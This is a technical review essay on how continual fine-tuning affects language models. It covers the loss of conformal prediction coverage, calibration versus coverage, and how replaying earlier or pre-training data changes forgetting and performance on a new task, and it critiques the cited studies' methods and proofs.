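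Shihab and colleagues also report that score drift explained 89% of the variation in coverage loss, while accuracy drift explained 18%. They measure score drift as the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of scores. Coverage is the value of the cumulative distribution at the threshold, so coverage loss is one of these gaps, and its close relation to score drift is largely a result of the definitions. The finding is consistent with the outdated-threshold explanation but doesn't test it against another. The 18% may be low partly because accuracy near the level of guessing can't track coverage loss. Across the ten methods on Llama-3 8B, accuracy loss explains about 79% of the variation in coverage loss, though this comes from a single sequence.

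Every task reportedly had 10,000 training examples, plus 1,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing, but Wang and colleagues list only about 2,500 training examples for RTE, 3,700 for MRPC and 8,500 for CoLA. If the researchers repeated examples to reach 10,000, they had to keep every copy of a calibration example out of training for the guarantee to hold.

The study's reference list also credits two papers on conformal prediction to the wrong people. These problems don't overturn the basic finding, because there is good theoretical reason to expect old thresholds to fail, but they make the exact sizes of the losses less trustworthy. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

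### Coverage is not calibration

An outdated threshold and miscalibrated probabilities are separate faults. Suppose a model gives every prediction 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, and a 90% coverage target sets the threshold at 0.95. On a harder task, it gives every prediction 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. ECE is still 0, but no label reaches the threshold, so every prediction set is empty and coverage is zero. Conversely, a freshly fitted threshold gives 90% coverage however poorly calibrated the probabilities are.

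Shihab and colleagues also tracked ECE. For Pythia-1.4B on the GLUE sequence, it rose and fell as the tasks changed, with larger spikes on MNLI. They associate the spikes with tasks that have more classes, but MNLI is the only one of the six tasks with more than two, so any other unusual feature of MNLI would explain them equally well. The starting accuracies also set a minimum for ECE. A two-class model's confidence in its top label is never below 50%, so an accuracy of 39% on QNLI means an ECE of at least 0.11 before any forgetting.

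Calibration replay doesn't help with this because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. A developer who shows users a confidence percentage, or sends cases below 80% confidence to a person, would still need to recalibrate the probabilities.

Other evidence also suggests that fine-tuning harms language models' confidence estimates. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) asked models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into common misconceptions. Fine-tuning generally raised the Brier score, where higher is worse, and the standard method raised it most. Adapting the learning rate to the loss limited the increase to 9.1 points. Some of that increase may reflect lower accuracy rather than worse calibration.

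Separate tools that estimate a model's confidence can also go out of date. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) found that trained estimators relied on features specific to one saved version of a model. Training them on several versions partly solved the problem.

Restored coverage is also limited evidence of retained knowledge, because refitting the threshold would restore it even for a model that had forgotten a task completely. On a task with three equally common labels, such a model would need sets averaging 2.7 labels to cover 90% of cases. Shihab and colleagues conclude that the old threshold is at fault and the models' abilities are not irreparably lost, but set sizes are needed to tell whether the recovery is useful.

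Pitsiorlas, Jamoussi and Kountouris (2025), in *A Conformal Predictive Measure for Assessing Catastrophic Forgetting*, had already used the size of prediction sets to detect forgetting. They trained a small image network on five classes, then added one class at a time. After each addition, they refitted one threshold on stored examples from all earlier tasks and measured the average set size on those tasks. The sets were larger when accuracy on old tasks was lower. Gao and Liu (2025), in *Model Uncertainty Quantification by Conformal Prediction in Continual Learning*, also linked forgetting to wider prediction intervals.

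These papers undercut the claim by Shihab and colleagues that research on continual learning and on conformal prediction had both overlooked the problem. Recalibration on fresh data was also a familiar remedy. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), which appeared two months earlier, calls it the standard response when developers update an agent. Shihab and colleagues add an estimate of how much coverage is lost without recalibration, and a comparison with replay.

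### Unknown tasks and new data

A separate threshold for each task works only if the system knows which task a question belongs to. Zhou and Cheng (2026) drop that requirement in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*. They fine-tuned models on one domain of questions after another and kept 2,000 examples from each. At test time, they assigned every question to the domain it most resembled, then corrected the counts for known errors in that assignment.

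Suppose the sorter puts 90% of history questions under history and the rest under sport, and puts 20% of sport questions under history. If it puts 620 of 1,000 test questions under history, the true number of history questions, $h$, satisfies $0.9h + 0.2(1000-h) = 620$, so $h$ is 600. Zhou and Cheng then reweight the stored examples to match the estimated mixture.

On trivia questions, unweighted calibration gave too little coverage when a hard domain dominated the test and too much when an easy one did. Reweighting kept coverage close to the target. For 95% coverage, Llama-3.1-8B's answer sets averaged 10.5 answers per question when entertainment dominated and 4.3 when geography, the domain it had trained on most recently, did.

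Zhou and Cheng also have to refresh their calibration data after each stage of fine-tuning. They sample new answers to the calibration questions because answers from an earlier version of the model aren't comparable. For open-ended questions, which need many sampled answers each, this takes much more computation than rescoring 200 multiple-choice examples.

Neither study helps with a domain for which there are no labelled examples. The method in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) needs only unlabelled prompts from the new domain. It gives more weight to calibration examples whose prompts resemble the new ones, and its coverage was more reliable than that of ordinary conformal prediction across subjects of MMLU. In the inequality above, this weighting addresses the change in the data, whereas refitting addresses the change in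 the model. The study keeps the model fixed, so it doesn't test whether replay would improve coverage on an unseen domain.

Setting examples aside for calibration also means not training on them. In *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026) avoid this by scoring each new example with the current model before training on it. To decide whether a candidate label belongs in a prediction set, they compare it with every past example, using the model as it was when that example arrived. For a 90% target, they prove coverage of at least 80% however the model changes, and closer to 90% if training is stable. The proof assumes that every order of the examples is equally likely. Continual fine-tuning on a steady stream of similar requests might meet that condition, but a sequence that moves from legal questions to news topics does not.

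## Replay of pre-training data during fine-tuning

The replay in the previous section used examples from earlier fine-tuning tasks. Developers can also replay general pre-training text, usually so that a model keeps its general abilities while it learns a specialty. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that this can also make the model better at the specialty.

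### The same text in a different order

Kotha and Liang trained models with 150 million parameters on about 4 billion tokens, mostly generic web text from C4. The target data was only 4 million tokens of maths (FineMath), code (StarCoder) or instruction-following examples (Flan), repeated many times during training.

Stage 1 used generic text alone, and stage 2 used the target data, with or without more generic text. The replay fraction is the share of stage 2 steps spent on generic text. When the researchers raised it, they shortened stage 1 to keep the total number of steps the same. The table shows the step counts for 64 passes over the target data, the most possible before the models overfitted.

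| Replay fraction | Stage 1, generic | Stage 2, generic | Stage 2, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 960 | 0 | 64 |
| 25% | 939 | 21 | 64 |
| 50% | 896 | 64 | 64 |
| 75% | 768 | 192 | 64 |
| 87.5% | 512 | 448 | 64 |

Every run has 960 generic steps and 64 target steps, so replay only moves generic text to later in training. This makes the experiment a better test of order than most replay studies. It still isn't a pure test, because each stage has its own learning-rate schedule, and a longer stage 2 changes the learning rates at which the model sees the target data. The replayed text also comes from C4 documents the model hasn't read before.

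### How much target data replay saves

The researchers measured negative log-likelihood (NLL) on held-out target data and converted it into data efficiency. They first trained models with a reference recipe, which spreads the target data evenly through training, on 4 to 64 million target tokens. A curve fitted to those results gives $D_{\text{ref}}(L)$, the amount of target data the recipe needs to reach a loss of $L$. The gain from replay is then

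$$\frac{D_{\text{ref}}(L_{\text{replay}})}{D_{\text{ref}}(L_{\text{no replay}})}$$

If the recipe needed 10 million tokens to match fine-tuning without replay and 18.7 million to match fine-tuning with replay, the gain would be 1.87.

| Change | Compared with | Flan | FineMath | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay in stage 2 | Standard fine-tuning | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.09 |
| One learning-rate schedule for both stages | Standard fine-tuning | 2.77 | 6.37 | 9.92 |
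| One schedule, with replay | One schedule | 2.06 | 1.85 | 1.53 |
| One schedule, with replay and some target data in stage 1 | One schedule | 4.80 | 2.49 | 1.53 |

Some replay was better than none for all three specialties. Code tolerated the least replay, probably because C4 leaves out pages containing curly braces and so has little code. Loss fell by fairly similar amounts across the specialties, so the range from 1.09 to 1.87 partly reflects the shapes of the reference curves, because where a curve is flat, even a small reduction in loss takes a lot more data.

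In the second row, the researchers kept the learning rate constant for most of training and lowered it sharply over the last 10%, without restarting the optimizer between stages. This gave a larger gain than replay did on every specialty. Replay stopped helping when three quarters of the target data had appeared in stage 1, so its benefit seems to depend on an abrupt change from one kind of text to another.

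Kotha and Liang then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. One learned to choose the next action in recorded web-browsing sessions. Replaying general instructions raised its accuracy by up to 4.5%, from 32.9% without replay. The test sessions came from the same distribution as the training data, so this experiment did not test accuracy under shift. Another model was trained on 200 million tokens of Basque. Replaying English web text raised its accuracy on Basque commonsense questions by up to 2%. On a test of 500 questions, 2 points would be ten answers, or about one standard error. Replay also helped with 40 million Basque tokens, which makes chance a less likely explanation. In both experiments, replay added steps to fine-tuning, and a replay fraction of 50% doubles its length.

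### Why old text might help a new task

Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why replay may help. The loss jumps when stage 2 begins, and replay may soften the jump or give the model more steps to recover. The model may also overfit its few target examples, which replay could limit.

They illustrate overfitting with a linear model that has 400 weights. Let $\delta$ be the correction that fine-tuning makes to the pre-trained weights. With $n$ target examples and $m$ replayed ones, least squares minimizes

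$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i - \delta^\top x_i\right)^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\epsilon_j - \delta^\top x_j\right)^2$$

where $r_i$ is the pre-trained model's error on a target example and $\epsilon_j$ is its error on a generic one, which is just noise. For inputs that are independent with variance 1, the second sum has an expected value of $m\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ plus a constant. Replay therefore penalizes large corrections.

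A direct penalty on $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ worked better than replay in the linear model, but the researchers could not reproduce this in language models. They tried weight decay, which was less effective than replay, but weight decay pulls weights towards zero, while the penalty in the linear model pulls them towards their pre-trained values. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* tests a penalty that pulls weights towards their pre-trained values. It reduced forgetting but did not improve accuracy on the new task, which stayed at 83.5% on one model and fell from 83.3% to 82.8% on another. Limiting the size of the correction may therefore not be the whole explanation.

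Replay doesn't always help the newest task. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on English web text, then French, then German. In a 1-billion-parameter model, 50% replay lowered the final loss on English from 3.70 to 2.50 but raised it on German from 2.00 to 2.33. In a 99-million-parameter model, the same amount of replay lowered the loss on both.

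### Three stages of training

A model that has learned a specialty may lose it when someone else fine-tunes it again. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, studied this with three stages:

1. Pre-train on C4, with or without some of the specialty data mixed in.
2. Post-train on the specialty, either music or instruction following, until validation loss stops improving.
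3. Fine-tune on 200 million tokens of something else, such as chemistry.

They trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. After stage 3, they measured the loss on the newest task and the retained loss, which is the loss on the specialty from stage 2. A high learning rate in stage 3 usually lowers the loss on the newest task but raises the retained loss, so they tried many settings and plotted each method's frontier, which consists of the runs that no other run with the same method beat on both losses.

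Mixing music data into pre-training barely changed the loss on music right after stage 2, but lowered it after further training on chemistry. Two models can thus look equally good at release but perform differently after a user fine-tunes them.

The models with early exposure had seen more music data in total, so Feng and colleagues also ran a version in which every model saw each music example once, in stage 1 or stage 2. They used 30, 150 or 300 million music tokens. Moving more of the data into stage 1 made the loss worse right after stage 2 but better after stage 3, so timing matters even with equal exposure. They conclude that the best split lies between the extremes, but they also report that retained loss kept improving as more data moved to stage 1, which would favour putting all of it there.

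### Early mixing, replay and dropout

The table summarizes how each change moved the frontier between new-task loss and retained loss. Feng and colleagues plot the frontiers but do not summarize the size of each shift as a single number.

| Change | 135 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Specialty data in pre-training | Better in all four sequences of tasks | Better with music, no clear change with Flan instructions |
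| Generic text replayed in stage 2 | Better with 1% replay | Little change with 1% or 10% |
| Dropout in stage 2 | Better | Better, but often worse on generic text |

At the larger size, replay still helped the model retain generic text. Combining early mixing, replay and dropout gave the best frontier between new-task loss and retained loss. A frontier keeps only the best runs, so testing two dropout rates on the smaller models gave dropout more chances to do well, which could account for some of its advantage. The settings for the larger models also list only one random seed per stage.

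To explain the benefit of early mixing, Feng and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network in which a feature with zero weight stays at zero. If pre-training never activates the features specific to music, post-training can improve on music only by changing features that other tasks share, and later fine-tuning overwrites those changes. Early exposure gives the music features some weight, and fine-tuning on chemistry does not change them.

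The assumptions of the proof contradict one another, however. Let $\alpha$ be the share of specialty data in pre-training, $\beta$ the strength of a specialty feature, and $s_{\text{pre}}$ and $s_{\text{post}}$ the strengths of a shared feature in the two kinds of data. The proof assumes that

$$\beta < \tfrac{1}{2}c, \qquad s_{\text{post}} - s_{\text{pre}} > c, \qquad \alpha\beta > (1-\alpha)\,s_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\, s_{\text{post}}$$

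Since strengths can't be negative, the third condition requires $\beta > s_{\text{post}}$. The second condition then gives $\beta > c$, which contradicts the first. The idea may still be right, but the proof doesn't establish it.

Feng and colleagues also looked for the effect in the public model OLMo-2-7B. They fine-tuned its instruction-following version on chemistry and measured the change in loss on 50,000 of its earlier training examples. Loss rose about a quarter as much on examples that the original pre-trained model had predicted well as on unfamiliar ones, even when the two groups started with similar losses. This fits the explanation, although predictable text might be harder to forget for other reasons.

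### What a lower loss shows

Both studies rely on NLL, which can fall because a model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better or because its confidence is better calibrated. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) separates the two effects by fitting a temperature on held-out data and comparing the loss before and after. The reduction in loss estimates the calibration error, and the remaining loss estimates the refinement error, the part due to poor discrimination.

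Here is a hypothetical example with two possible answers, in which each model has the same confidence in every prediction.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss | Loss after temperature scaling | Calibration part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 80% | 95% | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Replay, case A | 80% | 87.5% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Replay, case B | 84% | 95% | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

Replay lowers the loss by 0.12 in both cases. In case A, it only makes the model less confident, and temperature scaling alone would have done slightly better. In case B, the model also gives more correct answers.

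If replay works by limiting overfitting, case A is possible, because overfitting can worsen NLL without lowering accuracy, as Guo and colleagues found. Berta and colleagues also find that calibration error and refinement error reach their lowest points at different times in training. Choosing the number of passes by validation loss, as Kotha and Liang did, is a compromise between those two points. Retained loss is ambiguous in the same way. After learning chemistry, a model could have a higher loss on music mostly because its confidence had changed.

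Loss can also be a poor guide to accuracy. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 language models for *EvoLM* and found almost no correlation between validation perplexity and accuracy on reasoning tasks after post-training. They call the models miscalibrated for this reason, but comparing losses across models doesn't show whether any model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Qi and colleagues also measured accuracy with and without replay. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion more tokens, mostly maths text, and then on worked solutions. Without replay, it solved 19.3% of school maths problems. It solved 16.2% when generic text replaced 1.6 billion of the 50 billion tokens (3%), 21.0% with 8 billion replaced (16%), and 15.2% with 16 billion replaced (32%). The one improvement is about 1.1 standard errors on a test of about 1,300 problems. Qi and colleagues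 recommend replaying around 5%, but the best run replayed 16%, and the run with 3% did worse than no replay.

### From retained domains to unseen ones

Replay can preserve earlier abilities even without the original pre-training data, which developers often can't obtain. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on its own responses from before fine-tuning while it learns new facts. Scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 28.1 for standard fine-tuning. These benchmarks test abilities the model already had, and a model could keep them all and still fail on a new kind of question. Its confidence could also become unreliable even if its accuracy held. In *Continual Calibration* (2026), coverage similarly fell further than accuracy.

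Replay might preserve the calibration language models have after pre-training. Pre-trained models are generally well calibrated when they predict the next token, and post-training makes their calibration worse, according to research reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). Preserving this calibration would help on a new task only if it carried over to that task.

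*The Magic Correlations* (2026) gives weak evidence on this. It tests whether the pre-training mixtures, out of nine, whose confidence tracked performance best before fine-tuning also did so afterwards. For models with 240 million parameters, the correlation was 0.73 on commonsense questions and −0.41 on judging whether one sentence implies another. With nine mixtures, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and only one of the eight reported values does.

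The best evidence about unfamiliar inputs comes from robotics. *π0.5* (2025) describes a robot-control model trained on demonstrations together with captions, questions about images and other web data. Without the web data, the model was significantly worse at following instructions about objects that were absent from the robot data. The researchers think the web data taught it about a wider range of objects. If so, the model had already seen those objects in the web data, and the result doesn't show that replay helps with something absent from all the training data. Leaving out the web data also changes what the model learns from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when it sees that data.

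No study seems to have measured how replaying pre-training text affects a language model's calibration on an unseen domain, but other work shows that such a test is practical. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) added a calibration term to the loss and measured accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on tasks outside the fine-tuning data. A Llama model fine-tuned on science questions averaged 70.7% accuracy on other tasks with the term and 67.1% without it. *TRACER* (2026) measured accuracy and ECE for fine-tuned CLIP models on five shifted versions of ImageNet.

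The choice of confidence measure would matter in a replay test. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that fine-tuning tended to make token probabilities too high for the quality of the answers, while measures based on agreement between repeated answers tended to become too low. A replay schedule that lowered confidence might therefore improve the calibration of token probabilities but worsen that of agreement-based measures.
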